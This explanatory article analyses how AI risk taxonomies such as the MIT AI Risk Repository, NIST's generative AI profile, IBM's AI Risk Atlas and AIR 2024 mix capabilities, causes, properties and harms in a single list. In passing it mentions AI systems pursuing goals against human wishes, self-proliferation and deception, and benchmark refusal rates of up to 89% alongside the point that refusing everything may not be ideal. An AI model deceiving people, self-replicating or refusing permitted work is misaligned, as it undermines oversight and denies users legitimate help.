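# Mixed units in AI risk taxonomies: capabilities, hazards, harms and causes in one list

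## What kinds of thing does an AI risk list contain?

An AI risk taxonomy is an organized list of ways AI could lead to harm. Companies that build AI systems use these lists to decide what to test before a release, and auditors, regulators and writers of technical standards use them as checklists. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a count of at least 74 frameworks. The count comes from MIT FutureTech, a research group whose own catalog, the MIT AI Risk Repository, is the largest.

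AI risk lists typically contain different kinds of things, such as autonomous replication, fraud, misuse and opacity. Autonomous replication is an AI system's capability to copy itself onto other computers without human help. Fraud is a harm that a victim suffers. Misuse is a cause of harm, in which somebody uses the system for a bad purpose. Opacity, the difficulty of seeing why a system produced a given output, is a property the system has whether or not anything goes wrong.

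An entry's *unit* is the kind of thing it names. A *mixed list* is one whose entries, at the same level, have different units. For example, the catalog in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) has a heading for self-proliferation, which is something a system does, and another at the same level for financial impacts, which are something people suffer. Gipiškis and colleagues describe their headings as an aid to searching and explicitly not as a taxonomy, so the mixing is not an oversight.

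### One fraud from end to end

In an invented case, a criminal phones a company's accounts department and, in the finance director's voice, tells a clerk to pay an urgent invoice. An AI system produces the voice from a recording of one of the director's speeches. The clerk recognizes the voice and sends the money. By the time anyone asks the real director, the receiving account is empty.

| Unit | Question | In the voice fraud |
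|---|---|---|
| Capability | What can the system do? | Imitate a particular person's voice |
| Propensity | What does it tend to do when it has the chance? | Comply when a user asks for a real person's voice |
| Affordance | What do its tools, access and setting allow? | Speak over a phone line |
| Property | What is the system like? | Opaque |
| Cause | What sets the event going? | The criminal's intent to steal |
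| Event | What happens? | The caller deceives the clerk, who pays |
| Harm | Who loses what? | The company loses its money |

Most of these rows can change while the others stay the same. The same capability is also used to narrate audiobooks. A gifted human impressionist could cause the same event and the same harm without AI. If the operator of the voice system cuts off its phone line, that removes the affordance but not the capability.

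Opacity fits oddly here because it is not a step in the fraud. If the system had a filter that should have blocked the request to imitate the director but let it through, opacity makes it harder for the engineers to find out why. Opacity may have played no part in the first theft, but it leaves the fault in place for the next caller to exploit.

Regulators already use some of these distinctions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites European Commission guidance on frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose systems. The guidance separates capabilities (such as skill at cyberattacks) from propensities (such as hallucination) and affordances, and puts properties and context under a further heading. Ziosi and colleagues find that many developers' own safety frameworks concentrate on capabilities and propensities and treat affordances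 less systematically. Such a developer would measure how well the system clones a voice but might never consider its access to the phone line.

### Risk, hazard, event and harm

Two documents give standard definitions of several of these words, and their definitions differ slightly. ISO 31073:2022 is the International Organization for Standardization's general risk vocabulary, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces its text. ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), is for people who write safety requirements into standards.

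In ISO 31073, a *risk source* is any element that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination. This covers the criminal's intent, the cloning capability, the phone line and the opacity. A *hazard* is a source of potential harm. Ziosi and colleagues treat hazards as the class of risk sources that can, by their nature, do damage once something sets them off, such as high voltage or a pathogen. On their reading, poor data is a risk source but not a hazard. Classifying capabilities is a judgment call. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) counts them as hazards because the same ability serves good and bad ends, but acknowledges that the line is partly subjective.

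An *event* is an occurrence or a change of circumstances. A *consequence* is the outcome of an event for somebody's objectives. It may be good or bad, so the criminal's gain and the company's loss are both consequences of the phone call.

ISO 31073 has no entry for *harm*, but Guide 51 defines it as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Stolen money fits this definition a little awkwardly, and a weakened court or election hardly fits it, so a wider definition is more useful for AI, one that includes any loss to people, property, institutions or the environment. Gipiškis and colleagues also use a wider definition, but theirs makes harm a kind of event, and authors disagree about where hazard ends and harm begins. Guide 51 treats events and harm as separate. Its 2014 edition replaced the term "harmful event" with "hazardous event", meaning an event that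 can cause harm but might not.

The two documents differ most in how they define *risk*. ISO 31073 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes positive effects, while Guide 51 defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. The Guide 51 definition is more useful here because a list of AI dangers has little need to cover positive effects.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, complains that writers on AI often use "hazards", "risks" and "threats" interchangeably, and offers a small table as a corrective. The hazard in the table is a language model that produces text with a bias that harms some groups more than others. Separate cells give the severity ("critical") and the likelihood (between one in a thousand and one in ten), and only the three cells together describe a risk.

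### Why a capability is not yet a risk

By the Guide 51 definition, voice cloning is not a risk, and neither is autonomous replication. A capability has no probability of harm and no severity of its own. Guide 51 makes the probability of harm depend on people's exposure to the hazard, on whether a hazardous event occurs, and on the chances of avoiding or limiting the damage. For the voice fraud, the simplest version of that is a product:

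$$P(\text{loss}) = P(\text{call}) \times P(\text{payment} \mid \text{call}) \times P(\text{no recovery} \mid \text{payment})$$

The same AI capability can carry very different risks. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a company has a 10% chance of receiving such a call in a given year, its clerk pays 20% of the time, and the bank fails to recover the money in half of those cases. The chance of a loss is then 1% a year. If the company tells its clerks to ring the director back before paying, and the 20% falls to 1%, the chance of a loss falls to 0.05% a year, even though the AI system imitates voices as well as before. Severity can also change while the capability stays the same, since it depends on how much a clerk can send in one payment.

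Older industries write their limits in terms of harm or of failures close to it. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that a failure which would prevent continued safe flight should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Frontier AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead: levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) sets out the difference. A capability threshold identifies an ability that matters to some threat scenario, while a risk threshold puts a number on the likelihood or severity of an outcome. (The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.)

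Ziosi and colleagues object that capability thresholds mainly capture the possibility of harm and often neglect the surrounding conditions that make harm more or less likely. That seems right, but developers have a reason to use capabilities in place of risk estimates. They can test an ability before release, whereas nobody has decades of accident records for systems this new. The Forum acknowledges elsewhere that risk estimates for frontier AI are still mostly qualitative.

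### Threat models, and why people want shared words for them

A *threat model* describes who or what could cause a harm with an AI system, by which steps and with which capabilities. It arranges the mixed units in a chain, called a *pathway*, from causes and risk sources through events to harm.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two ways developers build accounts of how AI could contribute to harm. Analysts can start with a disaster, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and work out how AI might help cause it. Or they can start with something the model can do and project where it might lead. The Forum recommends using both, which could produce a mixed list, because a team that writes down its starting points will have harms from one exercise and capabilities from the other.

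A finished scenario contains more than either starting point. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), a scenario should include the initiating hazard or threat, the conditions that must already exist, the intermediate events in causal order, the barriers that might stop them, and the final harm. In the voice fraud example, the missing barrier is the rule about calling back. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also separates the actor, who turns a hazard into a harmful event, from the target, who suffers the harm. It distinguishes AI that improves the quality of an attack from AI that increases the number of attacks. A catalog might list one flawless imitation and ten thousand passable ones under "fraud", although they are different problems.

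*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* avoids the term "threat model" because its use in computer security implies an attacker, and some AI risks have none. The phrase "who or what" in the broad definition above allows for accidents.

The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers' threat models vary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that an internal OpenAI group approves that company's threat models and that no third party validates them. Outsiders who compare threat models therefore rely heavily on the published wording, which is ambiguous. The Forum, for example, uses "threats" in two senses. Its *Information Sharing* page lists "threats" and "capabilities of concern" under separate headings, and the threats are attempts to break into or manipulate AI models. In its taxonomy report, "advanced cyber threats" are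 attacks that people carry out with the help of AI models.

Auditors want common terms to help them design tests. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) points out that a person designing a test must specify what to measure, how to detect it and which causes to address, and that a flat list does not show which entry is which. Koessler and Schuett, cited by Ziosi and colleagues, say that shared taxonomies can also reduce blind spots, but warn that a taxonomy can look more complete than it is.

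### What a taxonomy is supposed to do

Logicians have long held that each step of a classification should have only one basis. Frické's *Logical division* illustrates the rule with an example from a 1918 textbook, which divides men into Americans, Englishmen, Irishmen, Frenchmen, Germans, mechanics and artists. A French artist belongs in two of these classes. Even if there were no French artists today, there could be one tomorrow, because nationality doesn't rule out a trade. With a single basis, the compiler can know in advance that the classes will not overlap. The voice fraud creates the same overlap in AI risk lists, because it belongs under "fraud" by its harm and under "misuse" by its cause.

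The other main rules are that classes should not overlap and that together they should leave no gaps. Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, turn these into a formal definition. A taxonomy $T$ is a set of $n$ dimensions, and each dimension $D_i$ is a set of at least two characteristics $C_{ij}$:

$$T = \{D_i,\ i = 1,\dots,n \mid D_i = \{C_{ij},\ j = 1,\dots,k_i\},\ k_i \ge 2\}$$

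Within a dimension, the characteristics must be mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive, so that every object has exactly one of them.

The definition doesn't specify which dimensions to pick, so Nickerson and colleagues tell the compiler to start from a "meta-characteristic", an overall theme that follows from the purpose of the taxonomy. For example, someone classifying computers by processing power will look at memory and chips, while someone interested in how people use computers will look at the interface. Nickerson and colleagues also want a taxonomy to be concise, robust, comprehensive, extendible and explanatory. Conciseness can conflict with robustness, which here means having enough detail to tell the objects apart.

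Many published taxonomies fall short of this. Nickerson and colleagues surveyed 73 papers that proposed one, classified 30 of them as giving no identifiable method, and found that some had presented plain lists as taxonomies. The rules also have limits. Frické notes that attempts to apply logical division to living things ended around the middle of the 19th century, because members of a species often share many traits without all having any one trait in common. Logical division works best for artificial classes devised for a purpose. Catalogs of AI risk are mostly of that sort, so their compilers could follow the rules.

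### Facets

Anyone who builds a single tree has to choose which property to divide by first. *Faceted Classification* gives the example of a pile of shirts. If they are sorted by style and then by color, someone who wants all the white ones has to look in several places. Similarly, the voice fraud falls under financial loss in a tree that divides risks first by harm, but under misuse in one that divides them first by cause.

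The alternative is to use *facets*. A facet is one independent question that the compiler asks about every entry, and no facet ranks above another. Frické's example is a jeweler who classifies the same rings once by price and once by gemstone, then combines the two to find the modestly priced diamonds. Nickerson's dimensions serve the same purpose. S. R. Ranganathan, an Indian mathematician and librarian, contributed most to the modern theory. According to Hjørland's *Facet analysis*, he drew inspiration from a Meccano construction set he saw in a London toy shop in 1924. His scheme supplied parts from which a librarian could build a subject when a book on it arrived, whereas an older library scheme listed every subject in advance.

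With facets, nobody has to decide whether to file the voice fraud under fraud or misuse. The actor is a criminal, the act is deliberate, the capability is voice imitation, the victim is a company and the harm is financial. A reader can search on any of these.

Hjørland doubts that existing facets can always express new subjects, since a new theory may bring concepts that none of them covers, and a new kind of AI danger might do the same. Mixed lists pose a more immediate difficulty. The jeweler can sort by price and gemstone because everything in the tray is a ring, but a mixed list may include opacity, which has no victim, and autonomous replication, which has no motive. A compiler who asks the same questions about every entry on such a list will have to leave some answers blank or describe a particular scenario instead of the entry itself.

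## Why does the largest catalog of AI risks mix its units?

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a free online database of AI risks, with two taxonomies for sorting them. Researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland maintain it. They copied the risks from other people's lists and kept the original wording, so the database contains whatever units those lists contained. To sort the entries by subject, the team took an existing taxonomy that already mixed units and added headings for entries that didn't fit.

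*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024, preprint updated in 2025) gives the fullest account of the work, and a shorter journal version (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures. The team aimed to create a common frame of reference. In writing about AI, they saw what psychologists call "jingle-jangle fallacies", where people use one name for different things or different names for the same thing. "Privacy", for example, can refer to a model that leaks its training data or to freedom from government surveillance.

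### Collecting the entries

In April 2024 the team searched Scopus, an index of academic literature, and seven preprint servers. The query combined terms for AI with "framework", "taxonomy" or "review" and with "risk", "harm" or "hazard", so lists of harms and lists of hazards both qualified. With citation searches and expert suggestions, this produced 17,288 records. A machine-learning tool put the records most likely to be relevant first, and the team stopped after screening 7,945, when more screening seemed unlikely to find anything relevant. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Later recommendations added 22 by March 2025 and nine more by December 2025.

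The preprint covers 1,612 entries from 65 documents, and the journal version covers 1,725 from 74. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) announced the larger collection as Version 4. Version 1, from August 2024, had about 770 entries. The initiative lists no later update to the risk database in the index of its pages.

Five authors extracted the entries, recording a name, a description and a page number for each. They took down each risk as its original authors had presented it, a principle borrowed from grounded theory, a social research method that draws categories from the data rather than from the researcher's prior ideas. An entry may be a broad category, such as "privacy risks", or one of its subcategories, such as "compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information".

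Copying the entries lets any reader check them against the source. But it also meant that nobody on the team had to decide whether an entry should name a capability, an event or a harm.

### Why there are two taxonomies

When the team began sorting, they found that their sources were of two types that would not fit into one scheme. Some documents described how, when or why a risk might arise. Others listed specific "hazards and harms" without discussing their causes. A category such as "humans create dangerous AI by mistake" had no counterpart in a document with categories such as "noisy training data".

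In the preprint, Slattery and colleagues explain this mismatch as a difference in specificity, between "high-level" causes and "mid-level" hazards and harms. In the journal version, they explain it as a difference between antecedents and outcomes. The journal version's explanation is better because a cause can be just as specific as a harm. Noisy training data, for example, is a narrower topic than discrimination but comes earlier in the causal chain. By the definitions in the previous section, noisy training data is a risk source and "misuse" is a cause, although the preprint uses both as examples of hazards or harms.

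The team built two taxonomies and classified every entry in both where they could. The Causal Taxonomy covers the conditions under which a risk arises. The Domain Taxonomy covers "hazards and harms", so it was not meant to have a single unit.

The researchers used best-fit framework synthesis for each taxonomy. In this method, researchers pick the most suitable published framework, sort a sample of entries with it, look for themes among the entries that don't fit, and revise the framework to accommodate them. They repeat this until the framework fits all the relevant entries.

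### The Causal Taxonomy

The Causal Taxonomy started from Roman Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Yampolskiy distinguished eight pathways by when an AI system becomes dangerous (before or after deployment) and how (on purpose, by mistake, through its environment, or independently, through its own development). For example, using a language model to write fake news for political gain belongs to the pathway "after deployment, on purpose".

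The scheme changed over three rounds. Coders, the team members who assigned entries to categories, found "cause" too broad, because intent and timing also seemed to be part of a cause, so they replaced it with "actor". An outside expert then objected that this could blur AI tools with AI agents: people kill people with guns, but guns are not actors. The team settled on "entity". The final version asks three questions:

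| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Entity: whose decision or action causes the risk? | Human, AI, other |
| Intent: is it an expected outcome of pursuing a goal? | Intentional, unintentional, other |
| Timing: when does it occur? | Before deployment, after deployment, other |

These are facets, and they fit Nickerson's definition of a taxonomy well because each classified entry has exactly one answer to each question. The answer is "other" for cases that are ambiguous or span two answers.

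The question about the entity makes sense only if there was a decision or an action. It works for the voice fraud, where the answer is the criminal, but not for opacity, which is a property, or for a capability that nobody has used. Yet according to the preprint, coders attributed 53% of the entries on lack of transparency, and 91% of those on dangerous capabilities, to a decision or action by an AI system.

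The coders followed the wording of their sources, so a phrase like "the model generates" counted as an action by the AI. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that some authors ultimately blamed developers for biased output but made the AI system the subject of their sentences, so the biased output was coded as the AI's action.

### How the Domain Taxonomy grew

The team based the Domain Taxonomy initially on *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022), by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind. The team chose it because it was highly cited and unusually comprehensive, and because Weidinger and colleagues had refined it over several publications. Two of its six headings are "misinformation harms" and "malicious uses". The other four cover discriminatory or hateful output, exposure of private information (called "information hazards"), problems in how people relate to chatbots, and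 economic and environmental damage.

The headings already mix hazards, harms and uses. "Malicious uses" refers to a cause, while "misinformation harms" covers the effects of false information, whatever its cause.

One author tried this scheme on 100 entries from the database. The entries that didn't fit were most often about failures and limitations of AI systems, their security weaknesses, competition between developers, and governance failure. The team created a seventh category for AI systems themselves and put competition and governance failure in the category for environmental and socioeconomic harms. The same author coded another 100 entries and then the remaining 577 of the 777 in the database at the time.

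In the last round, the team noticed one of the mixtures. The subcategory "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" covered both how AI systems behave and what they are able to do, so the team split it in two and called the new part "AI possessing dangerous capabilities". This was an improvement because it separated propensities from capabilities. But the team treated this difference in unit as a difference in topic, and put the new subcategory in the same list as the old one, next to lack of transparency.

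The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024) listed 23 subdomains. By the spring of 2025 there was a 24th, "multi-agent risks", which is based on how many AI systems are involved rather than what they do or whom they hurt.

Slattery and colleagues concede that an existing framework imposes a "lens" on the material. To guard against this, they coded entries by their exact wording. That protects against misreading the sources, but it cannot remove a mix of units that the sources and the starting framework share.

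### What five of the subdomains name

The finished Domain Taxonomy has seven domains. The first three cover discriminatory or toxic output, privacy and security, and misinformation. Domain 4 covers malicious actors and misuse, and domain 5 covers how people relate to AI systems, such as relying on them too much. Domain 6 is titled "Socioeconomic and environmental harm", and domain 7 covers the failures and limits of AI systems.

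Frické's rule of one basis for each division already fails here, since domain 4 depends on who causes the trouble and domain 6 on what gets damaged. The subdomains vary more widely. Five of them show the range:

| Subdomain | What it covers | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3 Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation | Using AI to gain an advantage at other people's expense | Harm, described through the act behind it |
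| 6.4 Competitive dynamics | Developers or states racing to build and deploy AI | Cause |
| 6.5 Governance failure | Rules and oversight that fail to keep pace with AI | Risk source |
| 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities | Abilities such as deception, cyber-offense and self-proliferation | Capability |
| 7.4 Lack of transparency or interpretability | Difficulty in understanding how a system reaches decisions | Property |

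(The numbers are those of the two papers. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the project's main web page on the database, fraud is 4.2 and cyberattacks are 4.3.)

Fraud is the closest of the five to a harm, although its description is about what the perpetrator does. Its examples include student plagiarism and humiliating sexual images, so the victim does not always lose money.

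Competitive dynamics is listed in a domain with "harm" in its title, but a race between developers does not injure anyone by itself. According to the entry's description, the race makes developers more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems. Those systems then cause the harm, perhaps through a failure that belongs in domain 7.

Governance failure is at a similar distance from the harm. A weak regulator is a missing barrier, like the lack of a callback rule in the voice fraud. "Cause" is not quite the right word for it, because a weak regulator does not start an accident. In the preprint's longer description, Slattery and colleagues define governance failure as the "risks and harms" that arise when institutions fall short, which changes the unit from the missing barrier to its consequences. The rest of that description is about the barrier again: unclear liability, slow lawmaking,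 and companies that know more about their systems than regulators do.

Most of the dangerous capabilities in 7.2 are capabilities, as the name suggests, but the subdomain also covers some that a system gains by using tools or that a user provides. Those are closer to affordances. A developer could remove some of them by disconnecting a tool, without changing the model.

Lack of transparency is a property, as in the voice fraud example. Its description also lists consequences, such as mistrust, difficulty holding anyone accountable, and errors that nobody can find and correct.

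In the journal version, Slattery and colleagues sometimes describe the Domain Taxonomy as a classification of "consequent harms", or of risks by their effects. That description fits environmental harm and unfair discrimination, but not competitive dynamics or governance failure, which help explain why a risk arises and so count as antecedents by the team's own account. "Hazards and harms", the phrase they use elsewhere, is more accurate, but only if "hazard" is broad enough to include those two categories.

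### Cyberattacks and the ability to carry them out

Subdomain 4.2, "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm", is about what somebody does with an AI system, while 7.2 is about what the system can do, but the two overlap heavily. A source document's entry "AI systems could write more effective malware" would fit both 4.2, which covers the use of AI to develop cyber weapons, and 7.2, which covers AI systems with capabilities for cyber-offense and weapons development.

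The two subdomains describe different stages of the same pathway. According to the description of 7.2, a capability may lead to mass harm through malicious people, misaligned AI systems (whose goals conflict with those of their designers or users), or system failures. The preprint refers readers to domain 4 for capabilities that people direct, and to 7.1 for those that an AI system uses for its own goals. A criminal's malware attack therefore involves both the capability in 7.2 and the act in 4.2. Both subdomains include entries from *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023), a paper by Toby Shevlane and colleagues about testing for dangerous capabilities.

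Slattery and colleagues say that their domains are not mutually exclusive, though elsewhere in the preprint they criticize existing taxonomies for the same fault. Their coding rule still puts each entry in the single most relevant subdomain. They give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could go under misinformation or under malicious actors. The Domain Taxonomy records only the subdomain the coder picks. The Causal Taxonomy puts an entry that fits two answers under "other", so the reader can at least see that it was not a clear case.

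A reader who wants everything about AI and hacking will therefore miss the entries coded under 7.2 if they search only 4.2. The Causal Taxonomy will not bring them together either, because coders named humans as the responsible entity for 76% of the entries in 4.2 and AI for 91% of those in 7.2. Some of that gap is real, because 7.2 includes scenarios in which an AI system acts against human wishes. But some of it probably reflects whether an entry was worded as "criminals may use AI to..." or "AI may be able to...".

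The voice fraud would be just as hard to place. The preprint mentions cloned voices in a passage about phishing under subdomain 4.1, which covers disinformation and influence at scale. Its description of 4.3 includes scammers who impersonate a trusted contact. Subdomain 7.2 includes the ability to persuade people to hand over property, which might apply if the AI system conducted the call itself.

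An early draft gave autonomous weapons their own subcategory in the category for AI systems. The final version puts them in subcategory 4.2, in the domain for malicious actors and misuse, because Slattery and colleagues attribute most of these risks to deliberate human decisions. They acknowledge that the weapons can also fail in ways nobody intended, and such failures fit poorly in that domain.

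Nobody knows how often another coder would choose differently. A single reviewer coded each entry and discussed unclear ones with the team. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says one author does both the extraction and the coding for updates since Version 2. Slattery and colleagues say they have not tested whether independent users can reliably sort new risks with the taxonomies, and they recommend such a study.

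### Definitions and discarded entries

A shared definition of risk might have kept some of these units out, but only eight of the preprint's 65 documents explicitly defined risk, and those definitions differed. Steimers and Schneider used a version of the ISO 31073 definition, Gipiškis and colleagues used the one in Guide 51, and Hendrycks and Mazeika defined risk as hazard multiplied by exposure and vulnerability. Most of the eight definitions involve probability and severity, neither of which the database records. Across the collection, authors also called their entries "harms", "ethical issues" or "social impacts".

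The team takes its definition of risk from the Society for Risk Analysis, a scholarly association. An AI risk is "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" associated with developing or deploying AI. Because an occurrence is an event, opacity and self-proliferation skills are not risks on a strict reading, though either might contribute to one. A looser reading would include anything that could lead to an unfortunate occurrence.

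The team applied the definition loosely, discarding only 87 entries for not fitting it, about 5% of the 1,612 in the preprint. One was "governance - regulation", discarded because its source document did not describe how regulation was itself a risk. The team cannot have been objecting to governance as a type of entry, because governance failure has its own subdomain.

Another 135 entries in the preprint gave too little information about entity, intent or timing to be coded with the Causal Taxonomy. In the journal version, Slattery and colleagues also mention descriptions that were too broad to code, such as "damage to political and economic institutions". That entry describes only a harm, so a coder can't tell who caused it, whether they meant to, or when. A taxonomy of causes will tend to leave out entries like this.

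### How the exclusion rules shaped the units

The team also rejected whole documents, which probably affected the mixture more than discarding single entries did. It excluded documents that discussed the impacts or outcomes of AI without specifying particular risks, and documents that discussed sources of risk at a high level of abstraction or procedures for assessing risk. It also excluded documents about a single category of risk, a single sector or place, or one very specific tool. The team added the rules on single categories and on risk sources and assessment after registering its study plan, to keep only the most relevant documents.

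Each rule makes sense for a general catalog, but the rules excluded many documents that would probably have used a single unit, such as those about sources of risk or kinds of unfair decision. They favored broad surveys, which had to fit everything from biased hiring software to bioweapons into one structure.

The team did not apply the rules rigidly. The collection includes Steimers and Schneider's *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* and a paper by Coghlan and Parker on harm to one group of victims, nonhuman animals. The database therefore contains some fairly uniform lists, but its structure does not separate them from the rest.

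### Instrumental and terminal risks

In the preprint, Slattery and colleagues acknowledge at least part of the problem: the database does not distinguish "instrumental risks", such as a poorly trained AI, from "terminal risks", such as an AI that causes harm. This is close to the distinction between a risk source and a harm. Marking it would help, but capabilities, causes and properties would still be grouped together as instrumental risks.

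Slattery and colleagues defend the database and taxonomies as a foundation for general use that "may trade accuracy for clarity, simplicity, and exhaustiveness". They expect specialists, such as technical risk evaluators, to adapt them. They also suggest that later researchers build an ontology, a set of component terms with consistent, shared definitions. The point about instrumental and terminal risks is missing from the main text of the journal version, though they do say there that the structure trades some precision for comprehensiveness.

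This is a persuasive defense of a finding aid. Someone looking for work on opacity can find it under 7.4 without needing a theory of units. A stricter team would have had to rewrite other people's entries or discard many of them, and either would have made the database a less faithful record of the literature.

The defense is weaker for some of the uses the team recommends. In the journal version, they suggest that organizations use the 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews and demonstrate due diligence by documenting how they address each relevant one. A design team can test whether its model can write malware, which covers part of 7.2. For 4.2, it needs to know who will have access to the model and what safeguards will restrict their use of it. For 6.4, there may be nothing in the product to test, because the relevant decision is whether the company will delay a release when a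 competitor does not.

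## Do other widely used catalogs mix them too?

Four other catalogs, built in different ways for different readers, also mix their units. They are a useful check because the MIT team copied its entries from other people's lists, which might make its catalog a special case. NIST, the US government's standards agency, wrote one of the four for organizations that use generative AI, and IBM compiled another for businesses. A team of researchers extracted the third from laws and company policies, and it mixes units much less than the others. An international group of experts organized a review of the evidence around the fourth.

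### NIST's twelve risks

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) is a voluntary companion to the agency's 2023 framework for AI risks in general. It defines twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, then suggests actions to manage them. NIST included only risks with some evidence behind them and left out speculative ones from future systems. The profile lists the twelve alphabetically, without grouping them, from "CBRN information or capabilities" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) to "value chain and component integration".

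NIST explains that it labels each risk by its "outcome, object, or source", so its list mixes risks *to* something with risks *of* or *from* something. "Environmental impacts" is an outcome, and "value chain and component integration", which covers poorly vetted parts from outside suppliers, is a source. "Data privacy" and "intellectual property" are objects, things that AI might damage. An object is not a step in a pathway, so these two labels don't name any of the units in the voice fraud.

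The definitions are more informative than the labels. NIST defines the data privacy risk as the impacts of leaks and unauthorized use of personal data, which makes it a harm. Six of the twelve definitions start with "eased" or "lowered", such as eased production of abusive imagery or lowered barriers to hacking. These describe what AI makes easier for people to do, so they are closest to capabilities.

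"Information security" covers two different problems. AI can help attackers break into other systems, which is a capability, and AI systems are themselves vulnerable to attack, which is a property. A hospital can reduce the second problem by securing its own AI system, but it can't control the AI systems that attackers use.

NIST's framework has a separate list of "trustworthy AI characteristics", such as being safe or explainable, and NIST links each of the twelve risks to the relevant ones. This keeps most properties, including opacity, out of the list of risks, though the value chain entry mentions a loss of transparency.

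In a footnote, NIST suggests regrouping its twelve entries under technical failures, misuse by humans, and effects on society, headings it took partly from an early edition of the International AI Safety Report. Data privacy goes under all three, which is hard to avoid when a label refers to the thing at stake. A model might leak a medical record through a fault, or a thief might use a model to extract it. NIST puts "Human-AI configuration" under misuse by humans, which the footnote also calls "malicious use". The entry fits badly there because it covers over-reliance and emotional attachment, and a person can grow too attached to a chatbot without any malicious intent.

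### The IBM AI Risk Atlas

*AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes a catalog that IBM built to give businesses a shared vocabulary for AI risks. A company can pick out the entries that apply to its planned use of AI and record why the others do not. The catalog groups risks by "where the risk originates," which can be the training data, inference (when the trained model processes a request), the output, or non-technical matters such as governance. A July 2025 revision added a fifth category for agentic AI, which can take actions by itself. This category holds 22 of the 95 entries. "Agentic" describes a type of system rather than a place where risks originate, and an agent also has training data and outputs.

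The entries mix units, which a division by origin allows. "Data bias" is a condition of the training data, "prompt injection attack" is something an attacker does, "hallucination" is a tendency of the model, and "impact on jobs" is a harm.

Some entries involve no harm to anyone outside the company. For example, "Data transfer restrictions" means that the law may limit where a company can send its data. This is hardly a risk by the Guide 51 definition, because such a law causes no injury or damage. The ISO 31073 definition, the effect of uncertainty on objectives, suits a catalog for businesses and does cover this entry, because the law could disrupt the company's plans.

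IBM does not apply its own basis of division consistently. Three entries on hidden or poorly documented training data are in three different categories:

- "Lack of training data transparency" is under training data.
- "Lack of data transparency" is under non-technical risks.
- "Inaccessible training data" is under output, because it leads to poor explanations of what the model produces. The problem originates in the data.

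The Atlas also splits a single pathway into several entries. "Personal information in data" and "personal information in prompt" are risk sources, and "exposing personal information" is the event they can lead to. This suits a company where different people look after the data and the output. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* says the Atlas matches the way developers work, but that its entries are harder to match to legal requirements because regulators organize risks by domain of harm.

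Two features of the Atlas make the mixing less of a problem. Each entry has a separate "concern" field that explains why the risk matters, so a reader can usually tell a risk source from its consequences. Groups also repeat across categories. Privacy, for example, is a group in four of the five, so a reader can collect all the privacy entries, much as they could with a facet.

The voice fraud would fall under "nonconsensual use", which covers deepfakes that imitate people without their consent. That entry's concern field describes disinformation and damage to the reputation of the person imitated, in this case the finance director. It does not mention the company that lost its money.

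### AIR 2024

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* sorts 314 risk categories into a four-level tree to give companies, governments and testers a common language. The team read eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, along with 16 policies from nine AI developers. They extracted every risk the documents explicitly mentioned, then grouped similar risks from the bottom up. The four top-level categories are system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks.

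The company documents were mostly acceptable use policies, which tell customers what they may not do with an AI system. So most of the entries are uses of AI, such as writing malware, or kinds of content, such as hate speech. The team left out companies' scaling policies, which track a model's capabilities to decide whether to release it, because it wanted risks that companies "take steps to legally prohibit". It also left out documents about general problems with AI models, such as hallucination. These rules removed most of the entries on capabilities and properties, whereas MIT's exclusion rules favored broad surveys and made the mixture worse.

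Parts of the tree work like facets. For discrimination, the team combined each discriminatory activity with each of 20 protected characteristics, such as age and religion, to get 60 categories. For privacy, it combined activities with types of sensitive data to get 72. Together these make up 132 of the 314 categories.

A uniform list is easier to test. In *AIR-Bench 2024*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) wrote 5,694 prompts covering all 314 categories and measured how often 22 language models refused them. The average refusal rate ranged from 15% for DBRX Instruct to 89% for Claude 3 Sonnet. They could use the same procedure for the whole list because nearly every entry is something a user can ask for, unlike an entry such as opacity.

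Some categories still don't fit the procedure well. One test prompt asks the model to decide whether a bank customer should get a loan. The worry is that banks may automate such decisions, and whether a model should refuse depends on the setting. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that refusing everything may not be ideal, since safety requirements vary by jurisdiction and use.

The list also contains a few harms. One, "Cause harmful labor-force disruptions", comes from a 2023 US executive order, and none of the company policies covers it. It would be hard to cover in an acceptable use policy, because job losses on that scale result from many employers' decisions rather than one customer's misuse.

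### The International AI Safety Report

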